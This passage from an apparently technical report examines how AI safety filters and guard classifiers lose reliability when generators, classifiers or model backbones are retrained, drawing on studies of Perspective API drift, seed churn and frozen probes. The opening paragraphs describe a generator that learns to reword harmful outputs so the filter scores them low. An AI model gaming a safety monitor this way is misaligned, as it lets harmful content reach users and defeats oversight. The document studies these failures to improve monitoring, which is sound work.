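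Suppose the generator in the example learns to reword all 300 outputs between 0.4 and 0.6 so that they score 0.02, without making any of them less harmful. Their average reward rises from 0.05 to 0.48, nearly the maximum. All 300 now pass, including the 150 that are harmful, so the total number of missed harmful outputs rises from 247.5 to 330. In the experiments, harmfulness fell under both judges, which suggests that this did not happen on a large scale. Neither judge was the training classifier, but language models can share blind spots, so human ratings would be a stronger test.

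Another ablation shows that the filter can miss even blatant harm. It used a second classifier to judge whether each prompt was safe, then rewarded responses that the filter scored low for safe prompts and high for unsafe ones. This was meant to make responses to unsafe prompts easier for the filter to catch. The filter blocked more of the 14B model's responses (305 instead of 33), but average harmfulness rose from 0.14 to 0.27 and helpfulness fell from 2.77 to 2.52. One response that passed began with a cheerful offer to help the user cheat on a maths exam. Llama Guard 2's policy may not cover cheating, in which case even a more explicit response would have passed.

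### Evaluating the filter after the generator changes

Older evidence from human raters also suggests that a filter's accuracy changes with the generator. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) reduced the toxicity of a 1.4-billion-parameter language model by removing toxic documents from its training data, filtering its outputs and steering its word choices. They measured the results with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Jigsaw. For non-toxic prompts, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5 fell from 44% to 1% with the strongest combinations of these methods.

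Human raters confirmed that the outputs had become less toxic on average. But after strong detoxification, they often disagreed with the high scores that remained, even though Perspective API had not changed. This was probably partly because toxic outputs had become rarer, which raises the share of high scores that are false alarms even if the classifier's error rates stay the same. When outputs crowd just below the threshold, the classifier instead misses some that are toxic. Agreement between raters and the classifier on the original generator's outputs does not predict either effect.

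An operator should therefore label outputs from the tuned generator before relying on the filter's published accuracy. Welbl and colleagues found that random sampling would yield too few high-scoring outputs, so they over-sampled these and corrected for it with weights, as in the sampling by score band described earlier. Operators can look for crowding near the threshold without labels by comparing the number of outputs there before and after training. For a generator trained with Boundary Guidance, however, that number should fall even if the generator has only learned to exploit the filter's confident errors, so its operator also needs to label outputs that score near zero.

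Boundary Guidance keeps outputs away from the threshold of one particular classifier. Ball and Haupt leave open what happens if an operator trains the generator with one classifier and deploys it with another, and the same question arises every time the operator retrains the filter. Outputs that scored 0.05 or 0.95 on the old version may score close to the threshold on the new one, and the new version may pass some of the clearly harmful responses that the old one blocked.

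## Toxicity classifiers retrained with a different random seed

Even retraining that changes only the random seed moves some texts across a filter's threshold. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, measured how many by training the same toxicity classifiers many times. Their classifiers are far smaller than current guard models, so the percentages are historical figures rather than estimates for current models.

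### Forty training runs

The researchers first compared eight popular toxicity classifiers from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and took the most accurate as their reference model. It has about 355 million parameters and is a version of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. Its developers had trained it on ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-generated statements about social groups in which the hateful statements mostly avoid slurs.

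Gomez and colleagues then fine-tuned the same base model 40 times on 4,601 examples from ToxiGen, changing only the seed. The seed determined the starting values of the final layer, which produces the verdict, and the order of the training examples. The rest of the network started from the same values every time.

The 40 models classified between 83.4% and 86.8% of ToxiGen's test texts correctly. Because the test set was small, the reference model's accuracy was uncertain by 2.6 percentage points either way, so a developer would have had little reason to prefer one model to another. The researchers discarded five models whose error was too far above the reference model's and compared the other 35. They repeated the experiment with a smaller RoBERTa model and 100,000 comments from Jigsaw's toxicity data. These runs took longer, so the researchers trained only 20 models and kept 16.

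### Two measures of disagreement

Arbitrariness is the share of texts on which any two of the models disagree. For n texts and M models,

A = (1/n) × Σ 1[at least two of the M models disagree on text i]

where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Pairwise disagreement is the share of pairs of models that disagree on a text. If m of the M models flag the text, it is

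PD = 2m(M − m) / (M(M − 1))

and the researchers average this over all texts. The table shows how the two measures treat a single text when there are 35 models.

| Models that flag the text | Counts towards arbitrariness | Pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 0% |
| 1 | yes | 5.7% |
| 5 | yes | 25.2% |
| 17 | yes | 51.4% |

Average pairwise disagreement is the share of verdicts a developer should expect to change when replacing one of the models with another at random. Arbitrariness is the share of texts on which the models do not all give the same verdict.

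### Results on four datasets

Gomez and colleagues tested both sets of models on ToxiGen and three other collections of toxic and harmless texts. All four are harder to classify than ordinary traffic. For example, the people who wrote DynaHate were trying to fool a classifier. Each table cell for the retrained models shows arbitrariness followed by average pairwise disagreement.

| Test data | Accuracy of ToxiGen reference model | 35 ToxiGen models | Accuracy of Jigsaw reference model | 16 Jigsaw models |
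|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 83.4% | 28.6% / 6.8% | 66.9% | 15.4% / 4.3% |
| DynaHate | 58.1% | 34.1% / 8.4% | 56.9% | 21.8% / 6.0% |
| Social Bias Frames | 64.1% | 34.4% / 8.7% | 62.4% | 24.4% / 7.2% |
| HateXplain | 67.8% | 31.9% / 8.4% | 65.9% | 26.6% / 8.5% |
| All four | – | 34.2% / 8.3% | – | 23.9% / 6.9% |

The rates also depended on which group a text was about. The ToxiGen models produced conflicting classifications for 35% of texts attacking LGBTQ people and about 30% of misogynist or misandrist texts. Among the Jigsaw models, arbitrariness was more than twice as high for racist texts as for misogynist or misandrist ones. Elsewhere the paper gives 38% for statements about race and 20% for misogynist or misandrist ones, but it doesn't name the set of models. The direction of the difference is therefore clearer than its size. Texts about some groups may simply be harder to classify,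 for instance because the hostility in them is more often implicit.

Gomez and colleagues argue that such differences are discriminatory because they make some groups' protection from abuse depend more on luck. They base the argument on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but acknowledge that the treaty binds states, not companies.

### What the 34% figure measures

The headline figure of 34.2% depends on the number of models. Adding a model can create a disagreement on a text but can never remove one, so arbitrariness can only stay the same or rise. If each new model has a probability q of flagging a text, the probability that M models do not all agree on it is

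1 − q^M − (1 − q)^M

Part of the gap between 34.2% and 23.9% may come from comparing 35 models with 16, because a larger set is more likely to contain a disagreement. If only one model in 50 would flag a certain text, two models disagree on it 4% of the time, but a set of 16 contains a disagreement 28% of the time and a set of 35 does so 51% of the time. Pairwise disagreement does not depend on the number of models, and by that measure the two sets are closer (8.3% and 6.9%).

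The paper's appendix shows the effect on a small scale. When the researchers put the five discarded ToxiGen models back, arbitrariness rose by 0.9 to 1.5 points on each of the four datasets. Pairwise disagreement changed by at most 0.3 points, and on HateXplain it fell. The five models were also less accurate, so the larger number of models may not be the only cause of the rise.

Gomez and colleagues compare the result to a judge who decides 34% of cases by flipping a coin. If the coin were fair, two models would disagree on half of those cases, or 17% of all texts, but they actually disagreed on 8.3%. The researchers calculate that on a typical disputed text, about 14% of the models gave one verdict and 86% gave the other, or roughly five models against thirty. Some texts may still have split the models almost evenly. Their legal objection does not depend on these odds, because they consider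 the randomness itself the violation, however often it changes a verdict. The 8.3% is the relevant figure for an operator planning one update, because it measures how often two models disagree.

The classifiers may have performed poorly on most of the test data, but that explains only part of the instability. About 56% of the texts in DynaHate are harmless, so a rule that flags nothing would be almost as accurate there as the reference model. But on ToxiGen, where the models were right about 85% of the time, arbitrariness was still 28.6% and pairwise disagreement 6.8%.

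The researchers also ran all the models on WikiDetox, a set of comments by Wikipedia editors of which only 7.7% are toxic. The 40 ToxiGen models had a pairwise disagreement of 6.3%, so models trained with different seeds can disagree even on texts that weren't designed to be difficult. The disagreement was only 1.3% for the 20 Jigsaw models, but their training data included WikiDetox, and classifiers are usually more stable on texts they have already seen.

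### Agreement between versions and accuracy

With two possible verdicts, two classifiers disagree on a text exactly when one of them is wrong. If their error rates are e(1) and e(2), and both are wrong on a share b of the texts, then

churn = e(1) + e(2) − 2b

This is why the range given earlier for classifiers that are 90% and 91% accurate runs from 1%, when b is 9%, to 19%, when b is zero.

On ToxiGen, two models that each have an error rate of about 15% could disagree on up to 30% of texts. They disagreed on 6.8%, which means that both were wrong on about 11.6% of texts and each was wrong alone on another 3.4%. Retraining with a new seed therefore reproduced about three-quarters of the old errors. About 23% of wrong verdicts changed, compared with only 4% of correct ones. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found a similar pattern in their image classifiers. On ImageNet, two runs disagreed on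 5.9% of the images that a model classified correctly and 44.8% of those it got wrong.

Low churn does not show that a classifier is accurate. Any two of the retrained models agreed on 92% of DynaHate's texts, but if they were about as accurate on them as the reference model, both were wrong on about 38% of all the texts. The Jigsaw models were also more consistent than the ToxiGen models on ToxiGen's test texts, although the Jigsaw reference model was much less accurate on those texts.

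### Texts on which people agree

Gomez and colleagues tested whether the models disagreed only because their training labels came from people who disagreed. They used WikiDetox and a second dataset, Measuring Hate Speech, both of which include the individual labels. Models disagreed more often on texts where at least one labeller had differed from the others, although they had never been shown which texts these were. They also disagreed on many texts that the labellers had judged unanimously.

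Instability is therefore more common in borderline content, but it also occurs in other content. Ferrao and colleagues' relabelling of WildGuardMix gave a similar result. An operator who retested only the texts on which people disagree would miss some of the changed verdicts.

The strength of this evidence differs between the datasets. Every WikiDetox comment had at least eight labellers, so a unanimous verdict probably means the case was clear. Some texts in Measuring Hate Speech had only one labeller. Unless the researchers left these out, they count as clear automatically, though a second person might have judged some of them differently.

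### Repeating the test on a guard model

Current guard models differ from these classifiers in ways that could make them more or less stable. Many give their verdict as an ordinary word, so they need no new final layer, which removes one source of randomness. The order of the training examples would still matter. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that giving every run of a small image classifier the same starting values, but a different data order, reduced churn only from 8.0% to 5.7%. In *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers*, Hughes, Jha and colleagues (2026) found that the scores of borderline texts depend especially strongly on whether those texts were in the training data, in classifiers built on Llama and Gemma models.

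A developer can measure churn without human labels by training a few versions of a guard model and running them all on the same traffic. Pairwise disagreement is the better figure to report because it does not grow with the number of versions. It would also help to report this figure separately for the texts closest to the threshold, chosen by rank for the reasons given earlier.

The developer should also check how many texts each version flags. Gomez and colleagues compared verdicts rather than scores, so their measures include any disagreement caused by one version being stricter overall. If one version flags 10% of texts and another flags 12%, they must disagree on at least 2%. Resetting the thresholds so that both flag the same share would remove this source of disagreement. Any remaining disagreement would come from the versions ranking texts differently, which adjusting the thresholds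 can't fix.

### Predicting which verdicts will change

Small changes in score can flip only those verdicts that are close to the threshold, so an obvious way to find the unstable ones is to look at the scores of the current model. Researchers often use entropy for this. For a score s,

H = −s log s − (1 − s) log(1 − s)

Entropy is highest at s = 0.5 and falls equally on both sides, so ranking texts by entropy is the same as ranking them by their distance from 0.5.

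*Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (Prastalo and Jablonka, 2026) compares this ranking with one that requires a second training run. It uses nine chemistry datasets, on which a small network predicts, for example, whether a molecule can enter the brain. Each run drew a new random sample, with repeats, from the same training data, so the runs differed in their data as well as their seed. Two runs differed in accuracy by an average of only 1.3 to 4.2 points, depending on the dataset, but disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of molecules.

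The 10% of molecules with the highest entropy contained 21% to 47% of the changed predictions. A random 10% would contain about 10% of them, so entropy helps find the changes. Ranking molecules by whether one extra run disagreed about them did better on all nine datasets, by between less than one and 13 percentage points, with 25% to 60% of the changes in the top 10%. A reviewer who checked the top 30% would have caught 48% to 83% of the changes. Prastalo and Jablonka also report a range of 58% to 100%, but this requires ten runs. The same ten runs also appear to supply both the ranking and the changes it is meant to predict.

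These results suggest that a score band around the threshold catches many unstable verdicts but misses others. A single model's score can't show whether another run would confidently give the opposite verdict. The comparison might turn out differently for safety classifiers, which are larger and train on text. When a guard model's scores are almost all close to 0 or 1, though, entropy does little to separate stable verdicts from unstable ones, and a second run could be especially useful.

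Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that equally good versions of a model designed to estimate its own uncertainty can disagree on more predictions than versions of an ordinary model. The uncertainty estimates did help to identify the unstable predictions.

Training a model to be more confident does little to reduce churn either. When Bhojanapalli and colleagues penalised uncertain predictions on ImageNet, churn fell only from 15.2% to 14.9%, while calibration error rose from 3.7% to 6.2%.

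### Averaging several models

Fixing the seed makes a training run easier to repeat, but hardware still introduces some randomness, and the choice of seed remains arbitrary. An ensemble reduces the effect of chance by combining the labels or averaging the scores of several trained models.

How much a majority vote helps depends on how evenly the models split. If 14% of possible models would flag a text, two single models would disagree about it 24% of the time, but the majority verdicts of two groups of five would differ only 4% of the time. That split is typical of the disputed texts in Gomez and colleagues' study. If 45% of possible models would flag the text, using groups of five lowers disagreement only from 50% to 48%. Ensembles therefore make verdicts much more consistent when most models agree, but they do little for the texts that divide the models most evenly. For those texts, Prastalo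 and Jablonka point to earlier work on ensembles that abstain when their members disagree too much, which would allow an operator to send the text to a human reviewer.

A five-model ensemble takes about five times as much compute to train and run. It may also fail to reduce churn when the training data change. In the chemistry experiments, averaging five networks trained on the same sample changed churn by 0.6 points or less on eight of the nine datasets. Bagging, which averages five networks trained on different samples, reduced churn by 4.0 to 10.5 points on all nine. Networks trained on the same sample share its peculiarities, so averaging cannot remove them.

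Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested a method that needs less compute, co-distillation, which trains two models together and penalises differences between their predictions. Training takes twice as much compute, but the developer keeps only one model, so running the classifier takes no more than before. On ImageNet, co-distillation reduced churn between separate training runs from 15.2% to 11.5% and calibration error from 3.7% to 2.4%. Training a two-model ensemble and then teaching a single model to imitate it took three times as much compute as ordinary training and left churn at 12.9%.

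### Training the new model to match the old one

Operators who already have a deployed classifier can use distillation, which trains the new model partly on the old model's scores. The training loss is

loss = (1 − α) × L(new score, label) + α × L(new score, old score)

where L is a penalty that grows as the new score moves away from its target, and α sets how much weight the old model gets. At α = 0 the new model ignores the old one, and at α = 1 it only imitates it. Distillation adds no running cost. Because it keeps the new scores close to the old ones, it should also make a frozen threshold more likely to fit.

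However, the new model also learns the old one's mistakes. Suppose the old model gave a score of 0.02 to a harmful training text, which is labelled 1. With the usual log-loss penalty, the score that minimises the combined loss is the weighted average of the label and the old score. If the weight on the old score is α = 0.5, this is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.51, just above a threshold of 0.5. At α = 0.9 it is 0.12, and the classifier still misses the text. Distillation can therefore leave corrected errors close to the threshold, where the next retraining could easily undo the correction.

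Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023), in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, compared several methods for updating a model with additional data. They counted only negative flips, cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, because these damage users' trust most. The table gives their results for two text datasets, one of news topics and one of film reviews.

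| Method | Negative flips, news | Negative flips, film reviews | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the new model from scratch | 3.1% | 6.4% | one model |
| Start from the old model's weights | 1.7% | 3.9% | one model |
| Distil from the old model | 1.9% | 5.0% | one model |
| Ensembles of up to seven models | 1.2% | 3.2% | up to seven models to train and run |
| Use the more confident of old and new | 1.2% | 2.5% | two models to run |

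Starting from the old weights did better than distillation on both text datasets, but on most image datasets it lowered accuracy too much for Adam and colleagues to consider it usable. Ensembles did well, but the old classifier must be an ensemble too, which rules them out for most operators who already use a single model.

The method in the last row runs the old model alongside the new one and uses the more confident verdict. It can't produce more negative flips than the new model alone, because it departs from the old model's verdict only when it uses the new model's. It also works with a classifier already in use. A stricter version, which also requires the new model to have been more confident on average during training, reduced negative flips further, to 0.9% and 2.2%.

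This approach requires the two models' confidence to be comparable. In one of the image experiments, both models were overconfident to a similar degree, and correcting this with temperature scaling made almost no difference to negative flips. Successive guard models can differ much more in confidence. If a new release assigns near-total confidence to nearly all its verdicts, they will usually be chosen over those of a less confident predecessor, including in many cases where the predecessor was right.

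## Perspective API scores before and after retraining

A developer who uses another company's classifier through an online service can usually reach only the current version, so they can't distil from the old version or run it beside the new one. They also may not know when the classifier changes. The best-documented case is Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw that scores text for toxicity. Jigsaw retrained it repeatedly while many researchers kept counting a text as toxic if it scored above 0.5.

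### One score, many thresholds

Perspective opened in 2017, and Jigsaw later announced that the service was handling 500 million requests a day. It gives each text a score from 0 to 1 for toxicity, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Separate scores cover attributes such as threats and profanity. Publishers used it to moderate comments, and AI developers used it to test their models. Lucy Vasserman of Jigsaw told Tech Brew (2023) that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all used it to measure the toxicity of language models. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that used or studied the service. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models and another 29 used it to filter the training data for such models.

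According to a copy of Jigsaw's documentation on the modsys site, 3 to 10 people labelled each training comment, and the label was the share who called it toxic. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalised the scores to a dataset with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic texts. Where toxic comments are rare, a comment that scores 0.5 is therefore much less than 50% likely to be toxic, so the score is not a forecast that half of readers would object.

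Users chose their own thresholds because the scores did not determine one. The documentation suggested that social scientists try 0.7 or 0.9. A comment plugin from the Coral Project rejects comments that score above 0.8 by default, although Conversation AI, the project behind Perspective, advised against automated moderation because the models made too many errors. Most research on language models used 0.5.

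### The same texts in 2020 and 2023

That convention came from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset Gehman and colleagues released in 2020. They took about 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, and split each into a prompt and a continuation. Researchers give a language model the prompts and use Perspective to score what it writes next.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, sent the same texts to Perspective again in February 2023. The number of prompts above 0.5 had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. The study puts the fall at 49%, but its own counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way. The whole sentences had moved down as well:

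| Score of the whole sentence | Sentences, 2020 | Sentences, February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 25,000 | 5,228 |

Between 2020 and 2023, the number of sentences flagged at a fixed threshold of 0.5 fell by half, and the number flagged at 0.75 fell by almost four-fifths. To flag as many sentences in 2023 as in 2020, an operator would have had to lower a threshold of 0.75 to about 0.5, or a threshold of 0.5 to slightly above 0.25.

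### A shift in one direction

About a tenth of the prompts changed label. Gomez and colleagues' toxicity classifiers, which differed only in their seed, disagreed with each other on a similar share of texts, but changing the seed should not move labels mostly in one direction. After the retraining, changes in one direction outnumbered changes in the other by more than forty to one. If each changed prompt had been equally likely to go either way, about 5,100 would have moved in each direction, give or take a hundred.

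The prompts' average toxicity score fell from 0.29 to 0.19. Pozzobon and colleagues also calculated the Wasserstein distance between the old and new scores, which is the smallest average movement that turns one distribution into the other. For toxicity it was 0.097, nearly the same as the fall in the average. This suggests that the scores moved mostly downward, because the distance would have been larger than the fall if some parts of the distribution had moved up while others moved down. For the other attributes, the distance ranged from 0.046 for flirtation to 0.189 for threats, so a threshold on the threat score probably became outdated faster than one on toxicity.

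Some of the fall would have happened with any new version because of how Gehman and colleagues chose the sentences. Few sentences on the web score above 0.75, and some of those are toxic while others are classifier mistakes. The 25,000 sentences taken from that range include many of the 2020 version's mistakes, which a version with different mistakes would score lower. The 46% is therefore a poor estimate of how flags changed on an ordinary comment site.

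Scores also fell for continuations by five language models that Gehman and colleagues had published. Nobody had selected these texts by score, so selection can't explain the drop. The usual summary, expected maximum toxicity, is the highest score among 25 continuations of each prompt, averaged over all prompts. For GPT-3 on toxic prompts, it fell from 0.75 to 0.62 for identical texts, according to a summary of the study from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

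### Which version was closer to the truth

The new version looks better on the prompts whose scores changed most. A sentence beginning "Semen Padang Football Club", about an Indonesian team, went from 0.87 to 0.01, and a question about developing an IoT product went from 0.78 to 0.02. Most of the large increases were for prompts containing swear words in unusual compounds or spellings, which the old version had apparently missed.

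These are the twenty most extreme cases out of more than 10,000, though, and the rest are harder to judge. Prompts that changed from toxic to non-toxic often contained the words "black", "white" or "sex". An early version of Perspective had scored "I am a gay man" as toxic, so Jigsaw may have corrected a bias against mentions of social groups. Or the new version may have missed more racist remarks. Either would lower the scores of prompts with these words, so the scores alone are not enough to tell which happened.

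A fairly small number of human labels could show which version is more accurate. The evaluator needs labels only for prompts whose verdict changed, since exactly one version is right about each of them. With 200 randomly chosen changed prompts, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. If people called 60% of them non-toxic, the new version would be about two percentage points more accurate over the whole dataset at a threshold of 0.5.

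Several people would have to label each prompt, for the reasons given in the section on human labelling and because half-sentences are especially hard to judge. Pozzobon and colleagues note that ideas of toxicity change over time, so labels collected now might favour the newer version even if the older one had matched opinions in 2020. If the newer version did worse at 0.5, lowering its threshold might be enough to correct this.

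### Old and new scores in one ranking

HELM, a public benchmark of language models, had each model continue the same 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts five times. Its main measure of toxicity was the share of continuations that Perspective scored as toxic. HELM calculated this share only once for each model, when it added the model, so its table combined scores from different versions of Perspective.

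In April 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the continuations of all 37 models in the HELM benchmark, which was then about six months old. The toxic fraction changed for 13 models, but 24 changed rank, including at least 11 whose toxic fraction had stayed the same. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 10.7% to 9.0% and rose from 35th place to 23rd, while text-davinci-002 stayed at 10.1% and dropped three places. The least toxic models stayed in roughly the same positions, and the models added most recently did not change.

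Many of the models were nearly tied, so a small change in score could move a model twelve places. Between 17th and 34th place, the rescored fractions ranged only from 8.3% to 10.1%. With 1,000 prompts, a fraction of about 9% has a standard error of 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points, depending on how similar the five continuations of each prompt are. Using the same prompts for every model makes comparisons somewhat more precise, but the middle of the ranking was fragile even before Jigsaw changed Perspective. Mixing old and new scores is a greater concern because it favors newer models. Older models had been scored earlier and generally had higher scores, so a new model could look safer than its predecessors only because Perspective had scored it later.

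The same error affects research papers that copy their baselines from earlier work. UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, had a published expected maximum toxicity of 33.2%. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored its outputs a few months later, the figure was 23.6%, a larger drop than the improvement many such methods claim. They found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain the change. Relative to the other methods in the comparison, UDDIA now looked more toxic than before, and another method, DAPT, looked less toxic. The update had affected different kinds of text to different degrees, so a single correction factor would not work for all old results.

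Researchers report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, and most used the 2020 scores to divide the prompts even when they rescored the continuations. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts too, measured toxicity rose, especially in the toxic group. The prompts that changed label were probably milder than most toxic prompts and harsher than most non-toxic ones. Moving them from the toxic group to the non-toxic group can raise the average toxicity of both, even if the continuations stay the same. Keeping the 2020 prompt scores therefore made models look less toxic than they would have if one version of the API had scored both prompts and continuations.

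### Version numbers, dates and control sets

Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group, but it told users there that it could not notify them of every update and that scores might change without notice. Pozzobon and colleagues ask providers to number their versions and announce updates consistently. They ask researchers to publish the texts their models generated, with the scores and scoring dates, and to rescore earlier texts before making comparisons with them. They advise treating published scores as out of date if the earlier texts are not public.

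One proposal for benchmarks that keep growing is a control set, a fixed collection of texts that the maintainers rescore each time they add a model. If its scores change, they rescore every model and mark or remove those they can't rescore. A control set would have revealed HELM's problem without any help from Jigsaw.

An operator with a frozen threshold could use a control set, even a small one, in the same way. An update like the one between 2020 and 2023 would flip about ten verdicts in a set of 100 prompts. Smaller updates are easier to detect in the scores than in the verdicts, so the operator has to store the scores as well as the flags. In the worked example from the first section, raising every score by 0.02 changed only 0.3% of verdicts. A set of 1,000 texts would show three changed verdicts on average and, about one time in twenty, none, even though all 1,000 scores would have changed.

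An operator can use a control set to detect that scores have changed, but also needs human labels for its texts to tell whether the change is an improvement. Preferably, the set includes extra texts from near the threshold. Keeping the texts private is safer because the provider then can't train on them.

### The end of Perspective

*Get more for less* (2024) also rescored *RealToxicityPrompts* examples in September 2023 and found that the scores differed markedly from the published values. Such checks will be impossible after 31 December 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as Perspective API's last day. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind. It stopped taking new usage requests after February 2026 and offers no direct help with migration.

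Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, and they urge other researchers to archive their own scores with the query date and threshold. The archive contains identifiers and scores but not the texts, some of which may no longer be available. Developers of a replacement can use it as a fixed baseline by scoring the same texts and finding the new threshold that flags as many as the old one did. The archive can't correct older comparisons because it records a late version of Perspective, and the 2020 version is no longer available.

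A threshold chosen for Perspective is unlikely to suit another service. *Get more for less* found a correlation of only 0.60 between the toxicity scores that Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service gave to 10,000 texts. OpenAI has since replaced the model, so the exact figure is out of date, but the two companies also define their categories differently.

### Custom thresholds on OpenAI's service

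OpenAI is more open than Jigsaw was about the effect of upgrades. Its guide warns that custom policies may need recalibration and tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block. Developers who rely on the service's true-or-false flag leave the threshold to OpenAI, which can reset it with each new model. Those who set their own thresholds have to find the new values themselves, and the guide doesn't explain how.

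The guide's examples use the model name "omni-moderation-latest". Hartmann and colleagues object that the model can change while its name stays the same, as happened with Perspective. Their criticism is somewhat too strong, because OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) identifies a dated version and describes it as available through the API. Researchers can at least record that date with their scores. The dated version would protect a frozen threshold only if OpenAI kept it running after an upgrade, which OpenAI doesn't promise in either document.

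The developer sheet is little help in choosing a threshold because it gives no false-positive rate or recall at any particular score. For each category it reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. The values range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, so the classifier separates some categories much better than others. The tests also date from the model's release in September 2024. A developer with a custom threshold has to measure the false-positive rate and recall on their own traffic. The endpoint is free, so they could also rescore a control set every day and notice an upgrade within a day of its release.

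## Probes with a fixed threshold after the language model is updated

An operator who trains a probe on an open model can keep the probe and its threshold unchanged without depending on another company. The scores still change when someone updates the language model, because the probe takes its input from that model's activations. Shire and Kim (2026) point out in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* that such probes are already in commercial use. Kramár and colleagues report that their research informed the misuse probes in Google's Gemini.

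### How an update changes the score

To score a prompt, the operator runs it through the language model and records the activations at one layer, usually several thousand numbers. Shire and Kim average these over the prompt's tokens (words or parts of words), while some other researchers use only the last token. The operator then standardises each number by subtracting its mean over the probe's training prompts and dividing by its standard deviation. If z is the resulting list, the score is

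s = w · z + b

where w contains one weight per activation, b is a constant, and w · z is the sum of all activations multiplied by their weights. Unlike a guard model's score, s can be any number. Zero corresponds to an estimated 50% chance of harm, and the operator flags the prompt if s is at or above a threshold T.

After the update, the same prompt produces different activations z′, and the prompt's score changes by w · (z′ − z), which depends on both the size and the direction of the change in activations. Suppose a probe uses only two activations, with weights of 2 and 1. If an update raises the first activation by 0.5 and lowers the second by 1, the score stays the same, because 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 1 = 0. If the update raises both by 0.5, the score rises by 1.5.

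Real updates can change activations a great deal with little effect on how well a probe ranks prompts. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models, which are language models not yet trained as chatbots. He applied each probe unchanged to two successors, a chat version and a reasoning model fine-tuned on text from DeepSeek-R1. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Larger rotations did not go with larger losses.

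### Lost ranking and a moved operating point

An update can worsen a probe's performance in two ways. If it raises some prompts' scores and lowers others, harmful prompts may end up scoring below harmless ones. AUROC then falls, and no threshold can restore the old performance. If the update moves all scores by about the same amount, the prompts stay in the same order, but the fixed threshold no longer flags the same ones.

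For example, suppose three harmless prompts score 1, 2 and 3, and two harmful ones score 4 and 5. With a threshold of 3.5, the probe makes no mistakes. If an update adds 1 to every score, AUROC is still 1.0, but the probe now flags one of the three harmless prompts. If the update subtracts 1, AUROC is also unchanged, but the probe misses one of the two harmful prompts. An operator can fix this kind of failure by resetting the threshold. If the update makes the probe worse at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones, the operator needs a new probe or a way to map the new activations back to the old ones.

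### Ranking after quantisation and fine-tuning

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested whether the ranking survives. Duan trained probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, for four tasks: detecting harmful prompts, detecting high-stakes situations, detecting personal information, and telling unsafe prompts from safe ones that resemble them. Duan trained every probe five times at each of six layers, then froze it and ran it on updated versions of the same model.

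Duan tested twelve kinds of update. Five were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that the model needs fewer resources to run. The other seven were fine-tunes with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In some cases Duan merged the additional weights into the model, and in one he trained them on an already quantised model (QLoRA). Some quantised versions did not exist for Gemma, so he completed 2,520 of the 2,880 planned combinations of model, task, update, layer and training run.

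Duan set three criteria before the full run. A combination counted only if the probe's AUROC was at least 0.75 before the update. A fall of 0.05 or more was a "big drop", and an AUROC below 0.70 after the update was an "operational failure".

| Update | Combinations | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (three families) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
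| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

The contrast holds whichever cut-off from 0.03 to 0.07 defines a big drop. Quantisation caused a big drop in less than 7% of cases, and every kind of fine-tuning did so in more than 35%. Duan suggests this is because quantisation is meant to preserve what the model does, while fine-tuning is meant to change it.

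Duan's intervals around these rates are too narrow. The 1,680 fine-tuned combinations come from only eight separately trained sets of LoRA weights, four per model, since merging the weights changes almost nothing. Results for different layers and training runs of the same probe also tend to be correlated. The difference between quantisation and fine-tuning is large enough that it would still be clear with wider intervals, but the 43% could be quite different for another set of fine-tunes.

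Big drops were also more common for some tasks than others, occurring in 57% of combinations for personal-information probes, 36% for harmfulness probes, 21% for high-stakes probes and 8% for lookalike-prompt probes. One of the three LoRA datasets was about personal information, and training on it may have changed the activations that the personal-information probes relied on. Another was about safety, but training on it left the lookalike-prompt probes fairly stable. In a smaller test on 12 combinations, probes that read the model's responses lost more AUROC than probes that read prompts (0.082 against 0.030), which is a concern for operators who screen outputs.

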